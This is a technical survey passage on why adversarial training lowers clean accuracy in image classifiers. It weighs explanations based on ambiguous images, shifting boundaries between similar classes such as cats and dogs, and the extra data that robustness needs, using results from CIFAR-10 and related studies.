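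Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training widens the margin of deep networks more than is warranted along certain adversarial directions, to which they attribute the loss of accuracy. Their method, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), counteracts the widening by adding deliberately mislabeled examples to training. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, give the same explanation and add that the excess margin makes clean and perturbed examples cross over heavily.

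Training with a fixed radius can also fail to widen an image's margin. *MMA Training* (2018) proves that when the radius is no larger than the margin, adversarial training maximizes a lower bound on the margin, so raising the bound eventually moves the boundary away from the image. When the radius is larger, training maximizes an upper bound, which can rise while the margin stays the same. Training on an ambiguous image with a small margin could therefore distort the boundary without making the image any more robust. *MMA Training* gives each image its own radius, based on its distance from the boundary.

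Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, worked out what an ideal classifier would do if the perturbation radius could vary. For example, suppose a positive example A lies at 0 on a line, a negative example B at 6, and another positive example C at 46. With a radius of 8, making B robust means labeling everything from −2 to 14 negative, which misclassifies A even without an attack. A radius of 3 is safe for A and B, but gives C much less protection than it could have.

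Their solution, the neighborhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier, starts from the most accurate labeling of the inputs that actually occur. It gives any other input the label of the nearest one that occurs. Formally, if μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the regions where a positive and a negative label are likelier, and ρ is distance, the classifier is

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if }\rho(x,\mu^+)\le\rho(x,\mu^-)\\-1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

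On the line, this puts the boundaries at 3 and 26, so A and B keep their labels under changes of up to 3, and C keeps its label under changes of up to 20. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that the classifier loses no accuracy. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier protects a larger region around every input, although one can protect a larger region around some inputs by protecting a smaller region around others.

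With enough data, some simple methods approach this ideal. Nearest-neighbor classification, which takes a vote among the k closest training examples, does so if k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples. With a smaller k, the method can still reach the best clean accuracy but fail to become as robust as the ideal. These results assume two classes and unlimited data, and they do not cover deep networks.

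The example on the line also shows when a fixed radius forces errors on clean images. A and B are 6 apart, less than the radius of 8, so making one robust means misclassifying the other. If they were 10 apart, the boundary could lie 9 from A, where A is robust and B is correct but vulnerable. If they were more than 16 apart, both could be robust. CIFAR-10 images from different classes are far enough apart for both to be robust, so a fixed radius doesn't force a network to misclassify any of them. If a fixed radius does lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, it must do so through how networks generalize to new images, such as the clean cats in the strip between the best boundary and the one that training produced.

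### Removing the hardest images

The strongest support for the view seems to come from an experiment in *Data Quality Matters*. Dong and colleagues adversarially trained an 18-layer PreAct-ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times with PGD and averaged each image's stability rank over the runs. They removed increasing numbers of training images, lowest-ranked first, and trained new networks on the rest. As a control, they removed equal numbers of images at random. They compared standard training with PGD and TRADES on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

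Removing the lowest-ranked images first steadily reduced the accuracy lost to adversarial training, while removing images at random left it unchanged or increased it. On all three datasets, networks trained on only the highest-ranked 10% of images had comparable clean accuracy under standard and adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, PGD training even gave higher clean accuracy than standard training, which earlier work had reported only on MNIST or with about 100 training images.

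The low-ranked images also contributed little to robustness. Under PGD training, Dong and colleagues could remove up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of TinyImageNet while losing less than one point of robust accuracy. Adversarial training on only the more stable half of CIFAR-10 produced almost no robust overfitting and only a small loss of accuracy, which appeared late in training.

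Dong and colleagues suggest that the low-ranked images reduce accuracy because they are ambiguous. To test this, they fine-tuned a standard network for 30 epochs on attacked images, using an attack that pushed images toward one chosen class rather than just away from their own. Clean accuracy fell significantly on the chosen class, whether planes or cars, but stayed comparable on the other classes. The effect was not significant when they fine-tuned on high-ranked images alone.

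The view predicts this result, because a network repeatedly trained on plane-like images with other labels becomes less likely to label anything a plane. The feature view also predicts some of it, since the attack adds fragile patterns typical of planes, but that view does not obviously explain why the effect depends on the low-ranked images. Dong and colleagues chose planes, cars and ships for the test because the network was most accurate on them. They did not test cats, dogs or deer, the classes that lose the most accuracy.

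### Why the gap closed

The accuracy cost is a difference between two numbers, so it can shrink because adversarial training improves or because standard training gets worse. Let S be the clean accuracy of standard training and A that of adversarial training, on all the images or only on the easy ones that remain after removal. The fall in the cost is then

$$(S_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{all}})-(S_{\text{easy}}-A_{\text{easy}})=(S_{\text{all}}-S_{\text{easy}})-(A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{easy}})$$

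The right-hand side is standard training's gain from the hard images minus adversarial training's gain from them. The accuracy drop from adversarial training would shrink if hard images hurt adversarial training, making its gain negative, but it would also shrink if they helped both kinds of training and helped standard training more.

Dong and colleagues report results for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 before and after removing the lowest-ranked 20%. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

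| Training method and radius | Clean accuracy, all images | Clean accuracy, lowest 20% removed | Robust accuracy, all images | Robust accuracy, lowest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 83.92% | 82.26% | 48.12% | 48.24% |
| PGD, 12/255 | 76.08% | 77.85% | 48.95% | 49.22% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 81.73% | 78.16% | 48.18% | 49.35% |
| TRADES, 12/255 | 76.56% | 73.53% | 45.40% | 46.85% |

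Removing the hard images lowered the clean accuracy of adversarial training by 1.7 to 3.6 points in three of the four settings, so at the usual radius these images helped it on balance. If the accuracy gap between standard and adversarial training still shrank, standard training must have lost even more. The two sets of results are not perfectly comparable, because the table uses each network's most robust epoch, while the shrinking gap was measured at the last epoch. But Dong and colleagues accept the general point, writing that removing the images inevitably lowers clean accuracy and that standard training did better on the less stable half of CIFAR-10 than on the more stable half.

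PGD training at 12/255 is the exception. Clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points even though the network had 10,000 fewer images to learn from, so the removed images had been doing harm. Under this view, harm is expected at larger radii, where more perturbations change the right label. The view may also explain why TRADES shows no similar gain. TRADES trains the network to match its own clean prediction when an image is perturbed, so an uncertain prediction on an ambiguous image already works as a softened label. However, one comparison is weak evidence for this explanation, and removal lowered accuracy more with TRADES than with PGD even at 8/255.

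A useful image can still do some harm. Training on an ambiguous cat may help the network recognize unusual cats while the image's perturbed versions make it worse at recognizing dogs, and the table shows only the net effect. Xu and colleagues selected images by memorization score and found that fitting atypical images lowered accuracy on typical ones.

The ranking is also a problem because it comes from adversarial training itself. The top 10% are the images on which adversarially trained networks already did best under attack, so it is unsurprising that the two methods' accuracies are closer there. The result isn't entirely circular, because Dong and colleagues measured accuracy on the full, unselected test set.

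The mix of classes may matter too. Dong and colleagues mention balancing the classes when they split CIFAR-10 in half, but not when they removed images step by step. If they ranked all the classes together, the last 10% of images left would contain few cats and dogs. Networks trained on those images would do badly on cats and dogs under either method, which would also narrow the difference.

The comparison with random removal shows that the accuracy cost depends on which images are in the training set, not only on how many. It also shows that standard training gains more clean accuracy from the low-ranked images than adversarial training does. The previous explanation predicts the same thing, since a network that cannot learn an image gains nothing from it.

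### Softer labels and smaller radii

Changing how the network learns from ambiguous images is a better test than removing them, because the training images stay the same. Dong and colleagues did this by changing the labels. They trained one network with standard adversarial training, then trained a second to match a blend of the given label and the first network's predictions for each perturbed image. The blend depends on a temperature, which makes the predictions more or less confident, and on the weight given to the predictions. They chose both automatically so that the blended labels fitted a separate set of perturbed images as well as possible. On CIFAR-10, the predictions received a weight of 0.8 and the given label 0.2.

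The table compares this method with ordinary PGD training on an 18-layer PreAct-ResNet. The most robust epoch is the one with the highest robust accuracy.

| Dataset and epoch | Clean accuracy, given labels | Clean accuracy, softened labels | Robust accuracy, given labels | Robust accuracy, softened labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 82.67% | 84.26% | 47.35% | 49.05% |
| CIFAR-10, last | 84.91% | 84.47% | 41.42% | 48.80% |
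| CIFAR-100, most robust | 57.33% | 58.80% | 24.79% | 26.36% |
| CIFAR-100, last | 57.42% | 59.05% | 19.75% | 26.24% |
| TinyImageNet, most robust | 47.72% | 47.46% | 17.20% | 18.29% |
| TinyImageNet, last | 47.62% | 47.56% | 15.40% | 18.39% |

Softened labels almost eliminated robust overfitting but did little for clean accuracy. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 1.6 points, about 15% of the 10.4 points that the same type of network lost in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, and it had disappeared by the last epoch. Better-fitting labels did not always bring higher clean accuracy. An earlier version of the method, with fixed settings that fitted less well, reached 85.49% on CIFAR-10 and 60.04% on CIFAR-100 at the last epoch, outperforming the automatic version on both datasets.

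The mismatch between labels and perturbed images therefore seems to matter much more for robust overfitting than for the drop in accuracy. The test is imperfect because the softened labels come from an adversarially trained network that already confuses cats with dogs, and the second network may learn the same confusion from them.

Methods that vary the radius or counteract the excess margin gain more clean accuracy, but they lose robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected figures for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. PGD training reached 56.56% clean accuracy and 25.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, HAT reached 59.19% and 23.75%, and *MMA Training* reached 60.60% and 18.40%. The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little. Reducing the radius for every image also trades robustness for clean accuracy, so this trade is not evidence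 that ambiguous images cause the accuracy loss.

Some researchers have tried the opposite approach and made the network concentrate on images near the boundary. In tests by Dong and colleagues, one of these methods, GAIRAT, had 59.51% robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 52.07% for ordinary PGD training. But under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, GAIRAT had only 32.34%, compared with 48.12% for ordinary PGD training.

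In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues ran a more careful experiment on the boundary images in CIFAR-10, which they define as images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after a perturbation of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual radius. They reduced the perturbations of these images during training, either to 0.8/255 or to zero. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitably reduced perturbation raised clean accuracy. Doing the same to all the other correctly classified images severely reduced robustness.

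Perturbing boundary images by the full radius thus seems to lower clean accuracy without improving robustness, which supports the argument against using a single radius for all images. But images this close to the boundary are probably a small minority, and any small group would have little effect on average robustness, which may explain part of the result.

The gains are also small. The complete method, which adds a second ingredient to the reduced radius, raised clean accuracy on an 18-layer ResNet from 82.92% to 83.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.56% to 58.53% on CIFAR-100. On a larger wide ResNet, it changed clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points on either dataset. Wang and colleagues also think the perturbed image keeps its meaning, and that the network misclassifies it because the decision boundary is needlessly complicated. Their results are evidence that the usual radius is too large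 for some images, but not that the perturbation changes those images' correct labels.

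## The view that the boundary between similar classes shifts against the harder one

Suppose cat photographs vary more than dog photographs. A standard network can place the boundary closer to the typical dog, which leaves more room for unusual cats. If adversarial training moves the boundary back toward the cats, the network will misclassify more cats and fewer dogs. The boundary is also misplaced in the previous view, but because of individual ambiguous images rather than a difference between whole classes.

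On this view, the accuracy gap between classes is largely separate from the loss of average accuracy. When the boundary between two similar classes shifts toward the harder one, the gap can widen while average accuracy hardly changes. The easier class should then become more accurate on clean images, which none of the other views predicts.

### Two classes with different spreads

The theorem by Xu and colleagues concerns two equally common classes with d features each. In the hard class, every feature has mean η and standard deviation Kσ, where K > 1. In the easy class, every feature has mean −η and standard deviation σ. An attacker can change each feature by up to ε, where ε < η.

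If a linear classifier's weights have a fixed length, the spread of the score within each class doesn't depend on their direction, so the best weights put the two class averages furthest apart. These weights are equal because every feature is equally informative. An attack weakens all the features equally, so the best robust classifier keeps the same weights. The change of direction that Hu and colleagues described therefore doesn't occur, and only the cutoff can differ between the standard and robust classifiers.

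With equal weights, we can take the score to be the sum of the features divided by √d. The class averages are then at m and −m, where m = √d·η. If the classifier labels everything above a cutoff t as the hard class, its clean errors are

$$e_{\text{hard}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-m}{K\sigma}\right)\qquad\qquad e_{\text{easy}}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{t+m}{\sigma}\right)$$

The best cutoff is the point between the averages where an example is equally likely to come from either class. Setting the two normal densities equal and taking logarithms gives

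$$\frac{(t+m)^2}{\sigma^2}-\frac{(t-m)^2}{K^2\sigma^2}=2\ln K$$

The worst attack moves every feature by ε toward the other class, which moves the score by √d·ε. For the robust classifier, this is equivalent to moving the class averages to √d(η − ε) and −√d(η − ε), so its cutoff solves the same equation with √d(η − ε) in place of m. Clean images are unchanged, so we still use the original m to calculate the classifier's clean errors.

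The standard cutoff divides the distance between the averages roughly in proportion to the two spreads, so the hard class gets more room. The robust cutoff first sets aside the same distance, √d·ε, for each class as protection against attack and divides only the rest in proportion to the spreads, so the hard class gets a smaller share of the whole distance than it does under the standard cutoff.

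Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two features. The means are 2 and −2, the variances are 2 for the hard class and 1 for the easy one, and ε is 0.5. With these values, m is 2.83 and K is √2, so the standard cutoff is −0.40. For the robust classifier, the averages are effectively at 2.12 and −2.12, and the cutoff is −0.25. The paper shows the resulting boundaries on simulated data for logistic regression and a small neural network. The table gives exact errors, newly calculated from the theorems, and extends the example to larger radii.

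| Radius ε | Cutoff | Clean error, hard class | Clean error, easy class | Average clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | −0.40 | 1.12% | 0.76% | 0.94% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.48% | 0.50% | 0.99% |
| 1.0 | −0.07 | 2.01% | 0.29% | 1.15% |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 3.15% | 0.12% | 1.64% |

At a radius of 0.5, the gap between the classes grows from 0.37 to 0.98 points, while average accuracy falls by only 0.05 points.

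However, the robust classifier's average error under attack at the same radius is 3.87%, only slightly below the standard classifier's 3.99%. On the hard class, error under attack even rises, from 3.7% to 4.7%. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a standard network fails on every image under attack. The example therefore leaves out the vulnerability that adversarial training is supposed to correct.

### Why close neighbors widen the gap

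A difference in spread matters little if the classes are far apart. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) added distance to the model by moving one class away from the other. They proved that as the distance grows, the hard class's error falls and so does the gap between the classes, both for the best standard classifier on clean images and for the best robust classifier under attack. If the classes are far enough apart relative to their spread, more distance also reduces how much larger the gap is for the robust classifier than for the standard one.

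These theorems compare clean errors for one classifier with errors under attack for the other, so they don't directly concern clean accuracy. A new calculation measures only clean errors, using the two-feature example with ε fixed at 0.5, and suggests that the conclusion also holds for clean accuracy.

| Feature means | Hard class, standard | Hard class, robust | Easy class, standard | Easy class, robust | Increase in gap (points) |
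|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 0.026% | 0.036% | 0.018% | 0.011% | 0.02 |
| 2 and −2 | 1.12% | 1.48% | 0.76% | 0.50% | 0.6 |
| 1 and −1 | 14.6% | 19.5% | 9.0% | 5.3% | 8.5 |

When two classes are close together, a small difference in their spread produces a large difference in their accuracy. Even for the closest pair, the average clean error rises by only 0.6 points.

Distance alone can't create an accuracy gap between two classes in this model. If their spreads are equal, the best cutoff is halfway between them with or without an attack. With three or more classes, though, some can be harder than others because of where they lie. Lee and colleagues give the example of three classes in a row with equal spreads, where the middle one is hardest because it has a neighbor on each side.

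Suppose the three averages are at −3, 0 and 3, each class has a standard deviation of 1, and all three are equally common. The middle class then has a clean error of 13.4%, and each outer class has 6.7%. Making the classifier robust at a small radius doesn't change these errors, because the attack affects both sides of each boundary equally. But above a radius of about 0.85, the best robust classifier never predicts the middle class. Too few middle-class examples can be protected from attack, and misclassifying them all allows more outer-class examples to be protected. Clean error becomes 100% for the middle class and 0.1% for each outer class, so the average rises from 8.9% to 33.4%.

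This calculation is also new, and the effect it predicts is more drastic than what happens to cats in CIFAR-10 networks. The effect is closer to Ahn's result on CIFAR-100, where the worst class ended up with 1% clean accuracy. Crowding could therefore explain some accuracy loss as well as a gap between classes, but only where the perturbation radius is large compared with the distance between classes.

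### Cats among animals and cats among vehicles

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of similar classes by changing which classes a network had to learn. They used TRADES to train one network on cats, dogs, birds, deer and horses, and another on cats, planes, cars, ships and trucks. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second.

The cat photographs were the same in both cases, so their variety can't be the only reason cats are hard to classify. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed the neighboring classes.

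In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained networks to separate birds from one other class, either deer, horses or trucks. They chose these three because networks can distinguish them from one another about equally easily. Deer were the closest to birds, followed by horses and then trucks. The further the other class was from birds, the higher the accuracy on birds and the smaller the gap between the two classes, in both standard and adversarial training. As in the theorems, they tested the standard networks on clean images and the adversarially trained ones under attack.

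They also compared two possible measures of difficulty across all ten classes, using the internal features of a network trained with TRADES. A class's average distance from the other classes correlated strongly with its robust accuracy, but its spread did not, even though a difference in spread moves the boundary in both papers' theorems.

Neither correlation establishes a cause, because the measurements come from the network whose accuracy they are supposed to explain. If adversarial training makes a network confuse cats with dogs, the network will also tend to place the two classes close together in its internal features. A class's spread in those features may also differ from the spread of its photographs.

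Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, partly avoid this problem by looking at a standard network. They plotted its internal features for the CIFAR-10 test images and found cats close to dogs, birds and deer, and far from cars and trucks. They call this an unequal semantic distance between classes. In an adversarially trained network under attack, most confusions were among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs. They argue that ordinary adversarial training minimizes the average loss without allowing for these unequal distances, so a network concentrates on the classes that are easiest to learn. Their evidence for the distances is a two-dimensional plot, and they warn that such plots can distort the distances between groups.

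Horses are the only animal missing from the group of easily confused classes, and they are further from birds than deer are. Closer neighbors could therefore explain why deer lose more accuracy than horses despite similar standard error rates. A shifting boundary can also make one class more robust and another less robust, as happened to horses and deer when Ma and colleagues increased the training radius. But saying that horses are rarely confused under attack partly restates that they are robust. The plot from the standard network would be better evidence if someone turned it into measured distances for all ten classes.

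### How much the boundary between cats and dogs matters

Other studies also find that networks mostly confuse similar classes. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) reports that attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 network often changed its prediction from one animal to another, but almost never from a vehicle to an animal. So when adversarial training lowers accuracy on cats, ships probably don't benefit directly.

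*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* directly tests how removing a similar class from training affects robustness. Attacks made a robust network label 200 of the 1,000 cats in the test set as dogs. After retraining without dogs, the network classified 119 of those 200 cats correctly under attack, but attacks could still make it mislabel the other 81.

The same paper also weakened the protection of dogs without removing them. It used TRADES with the weight β lowered from 6 to 0.5 for dogs and kept at 6 for all other classes. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs. Cats gained about as much as dogs lost, as would happen if the boundary between the two classes moved.

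For clean images, the boundary with dogs seems less important. Before any adjustment, the TRADES network misclassified 290 of the 1,000 clean test cats. It labeled 88 of them as dogs, 160 as other animals and 42 as vehicles. Even if a shifted boundary caused every confusion with dogs, it would explain only 30% of the clean errors on cats.

Another comparison used clean cat images with the backgrounds replaced by plain white. Changing how the network trained on dogs reduced the number of these cats labeled as dogs from 59 to 24, but the number labeled correctly rose only from 742 to 758. An increase in cats labeled as other classes, mainly deer and birds, offset more than half of the reduction. Moving one boundary therefore helps much less when a class has several close neighbors.

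Lee and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied the perturbation radius by class during training. They proved that, of two equally spread classes, the one with the larger radius gains clean accuracy because the boundary moves away from it. Networks trained to separate birds from cats behaved this way. But in PGD training on all ten classes, giving harder classes a larger radius lowered clean accuracy on the worst class from 64.6% to 54.9%. They suggest this happened because PGD trains only on perturbed images, so a third class can take over part of the space around the clean ones. The larger radii did not cause this drop under TRADES, which also trains on clean images.

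### Do easy classes gain?

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised the clean error on every CIFAR-10 class in both networks, and on every SVHN digit. This contradicts their model's clearest prediction, that the easier class becomes more accurate on clean images.

A weaker version of the view might still be correct, in which some other effect lowers accuracy on every class while the boundary also shifts against the harder one. If so, the harder of two similar classes should account for a larger share of the pair's errors after adversarial training than after standard training, even if both classes get worse. In the worked example, the hard class's error was 1.5 times the easy class's after standard training and 3.0 times after robust training.

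The next table makes this comparison for four pairs of classes that *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* identifies as easily confused, using error rates from Xu and colleagues. Each pair lists the harder class first, meaning the one with more errors after standard training. The ratio is the harder class's error divided by the easier class's error.

| Pair | Network and dataset | Ratio, standard | Ratio, adversarial |
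|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Cat and dog | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| Plane and ship | PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 1.83 |
| Plane and ship | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| Truck and car | PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 2.39 | 1.56 |
| Truck and car | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| 8 and 6 | PreAct-ResNet18, SVHN | 1.69 | 1.49 |

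The ratio rose in three cases and fell in four. Planes and ships fit the prediction in both networks, while trucks and cars contradicted it in both. The ratios are imprecise because a standard network misclassifies only 18 or 19 cars in 1,000, and the ratios also include confusions with classes outside the pair. Still, they show no general tendency for the harder of two similar classes to fall further behind.

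The direction of the errors is another problem for this view. If the boundary between cats and dogs had moved far toward the cats, the network would label many cats as dogs and few dogs as cats. Benz and colleagues found that a standard network makes the two mistakes about equally often. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* found roughly the same balance between similar classes in adversarially trained networks under attack. This balance suggests that the two classes overlap more, not that the boundary between them has moved. Counting each kind of mistake on clean images before and after adversarial training would test this more directly.

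### The missing accuracy cost

The geometry gives a good reason why classes with close neighbors are hard and why their robustness depends on how training treats those neighbors, but it doesn't account for most of the lost accuracy. Average clean error rises by only a twentieth in the worked example, whereas it nearly triples on CIFAR-10.

Part of the reason is that every feature in the example has the same mean, so a robust classifier never has to change its weights. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) studied how much accuracy is lost without this symmetry, using two equally common classes with opposite means and the same spread. If the features vary independently, a robust classifier loses no accuracy only if the means of all features that differ between the classes have the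 same size, and that size is at least ε. They consider this "unimaginable to hold in practice".

For small radii, they also proved an upper limit on the loss of clean accuracy. When every feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a nonzero mean μᵢ, the limit becomes

$$\text{cost}\ \le\ \Phi\!\left(-M+\frac{2C\varepsilon^2}{M}\right)-\Phi(-M),\qquad C=d-\frac{\big(\sum_i|\mu_i|\big)^2}{M^2}$$

where M is the square root of the sum of the squared means, and C measures how unequal the means are. If all the means have the same size, C is zero and so is the cost. Otherwise the cost grows only with the square of the radius, and it almost disappears when the classes are far apart.

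For instance, if two features have means of 1 and 2.65 instead of 2 and 2, the overall distance between the classes is unchanged. With a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, making the classifier robust at a radius of 0.5 raises clean error from 0.23% to 0.25%. The loss can be much larger when the radius exceeds the means of many useful features, as in the earlier example from Hu and colleagues, where the radius is 0.75 but the limit applies only up to about 0.29.

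Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers with nearly perfect accuracy should be possible in theory when the radius is small enough, although practical training methods rarely come close. Their result applies to classifiers built with exact knowledge of the data distribution, whereas a network has to learn that distribution from a limited number of images.

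## The view that there are too few examples to learn robustly

An accurate and robust classifier may exist for CIFAR-10, but 50,000 training images may be too few for a network to learn it. On this view, learning to be robust takes more examples than learning to be accurate. If this view is right, clean accuracy falls because the training set is too small, and the loss should shrink as the set grows. In the theoretical model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, even unlimited data would not help.

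### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real datasets leave room for such a classifier. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one colour value. The table gives the smallest distances they found, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. For comparison, 8/255 is 0.031. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet's classes.

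| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Two images with different labels must be at least twice the radius apart for a classifier to be robust on both, and all of these distances are larger than that. The closest pair in CIFAR-10 is nearly seven times the radius apart. The smallest distance is in SVHN, at three times the radius, after excluding three duplicated or very noisy images.

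Yang and colleagues also proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart, where r is the attack radius. This classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class, as the ideal classifier of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri does. An attack can move an image at most r away from its own class, which leaves it at least r from every other class.

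These distances rule out the simplest kind of inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness, in which photographs from different classes lie so close together that no classifier could protect them all. They are weaker evidence about images outside the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that close pairs must be rare if none turn up in the test sets. Even two photographs of the same dog would usually differ by more than 0.2 in at least one of their 3,072 colour values, so the distances mostly show how thinly 50,000 photographs are spread. A robust classifier has to be right across the whole region occupied by dogs, and one could exist even if nobody could learn it from those photographs.

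### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the sample complexity of the two tasks, meaning the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy. In their main model, two equally common classes have opposite means in d features, and every feature has the same large amount of random noise. They set the noise so that a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number n needed for the same accuracy under attack lies between two limits:

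$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

where c and c′ are constants and ε is not too small. The lower limit holds for every possible learning algorithm. With fewer examples than that, no algorithm does much better than guessing under attack.

A new calculation shows how this happens. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 6, and an attacker can change each by 0.5. The learner reverses the signs of the negative examples, averages all the examples, and uses the averages as weights.

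| Training examples | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.3% | almost 100% |
| 10 | close to 0 | about 14% |
| 100 | close to 0 | close to 0 |

Each weight learned from one example is mostly noise. The errors in 10,000 weights largely cancel out on a clean image, but they add up under attack because the attacker pushes every feature against its own weight.

How much more data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is exactly 1 or −1, and rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. MNIST images are almost black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to the network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness. The layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

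Schmidt and colleagues also saw the shortage on real images. A wide ResNet classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

All this concerns robust accuracy. In the worked example, more data makes the classifier robust without lowering its accuracy on clean images, so the theorem alone does not explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

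*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a dataset in which each example has a string of large features, each either 1 or −1, and one tiny feature. Labels are assigned to the strings arbitrarily, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches the label. A standard learner can use the tiny feature alone. A robust learner has to ignore it, because a small perturbation can flip its sign, and must learn the label of every string separately. With 22 large features there are about 4.2 million strings, so 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. The robust learner can only guess the labels of the other strings, even on unperturbed inputs.

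Like the feature view, the data view holds that adversarial training gives up useful but fragile patterns. On the feature view, however, the remaining robust patterns are insufficient, whereas on the data view they are sufficient but take far more examples to learn.

Prach and Lampert found something similar in CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. A standard network trained without the first 512 components still reached about 85% test accuracy, although the remaining components hold only about 2% of the variation and a small perturbation can overwrite them. A standard network trained on only the first 16 components, which hold 72% of the variation, could fit at least 99% of the training images but classified only 43% of test images correctly.

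### How correct examples can raise clean error

Adversarial training amounts to adding perturbed copies of the training images with correct labels, so it is surprising that it can make a model worse. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case where this happens even though the true function is perfectly robust.

The task is to predict a number y from a number x. In nearly all examples, x is a whole number and y equals x. Perturbing x slightly leaves y unchanged, so the true function is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. Standard training on a few examples finds a straight line, which is right at every whole number, including those missing from the training set. Robust training has to fit a flat step around each training example. A smooth curve that does this has to bend sharply, and between the fitted steps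 it is wrong at the whole numbers missing from the training set.

With enough data, the training set contains every whole number and the robust curve becomes the better of the two. If the staircase has no slope, the robust function is a simple flat line, and robust training helps even with little data. The training problem is convex, meaning that the best solution can always be found, so a failure of optimization cannot explain the result.

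The same group's later paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, shows the effect with three features. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x₁ + 5x₃, so x₂ does not matter. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 5. A learner that picks the smallest weights fitting the data chooses (0, 0, 5). Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 2. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 1, 5). The new example moves the weight on x₁ closer to its true value of 2, but it also moves the weight on x₂ from 0, which was correct, to 1.

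Whether this hurts depends on how much each feature varies in new data. If x₁ and x₂ both have a variance of 1, the average squared error falls from 4 to 2. If the variance of x₂ is 10, it rises from 4 to 11. In general,

$$\text{error before}-\text{error after}=v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

where v is what the extra examples add to the learned weights, w is what the weights still lack, and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the features. In the harmful case the two terms are 11 and −18. The extra examples can do no harm once the data cover every direction, because nothing is then lacking and w is zero. The added example in this case is not a small perturbation, as it is in the staircase, but the cause is the same: the learner fills in what it does not know according to its own preference for small weights.

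On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy from adversarial training shrank as they added training images. Tsipras and colleagues had found the opposite, that adversarial training improved accuracy with small training sets and reduced it with larger ones. Both findings can be right. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* describes theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which the drop first grows with the amount of data and then falls to zero if perturbations are small, but never disappears if they are large enough to change the true answer.

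### Unlabeled photographs

If a standard network generalizes well where a robust one does not, it can label extra images for the robust one to train on. In robust self-training, a standard network labels a large collection of unlabeled images, and a second network then trains adversarially on these and the original images. In noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabeled data, this method provably gives a clean error no higher than that of standard training and a robust error equal to its own clean error.

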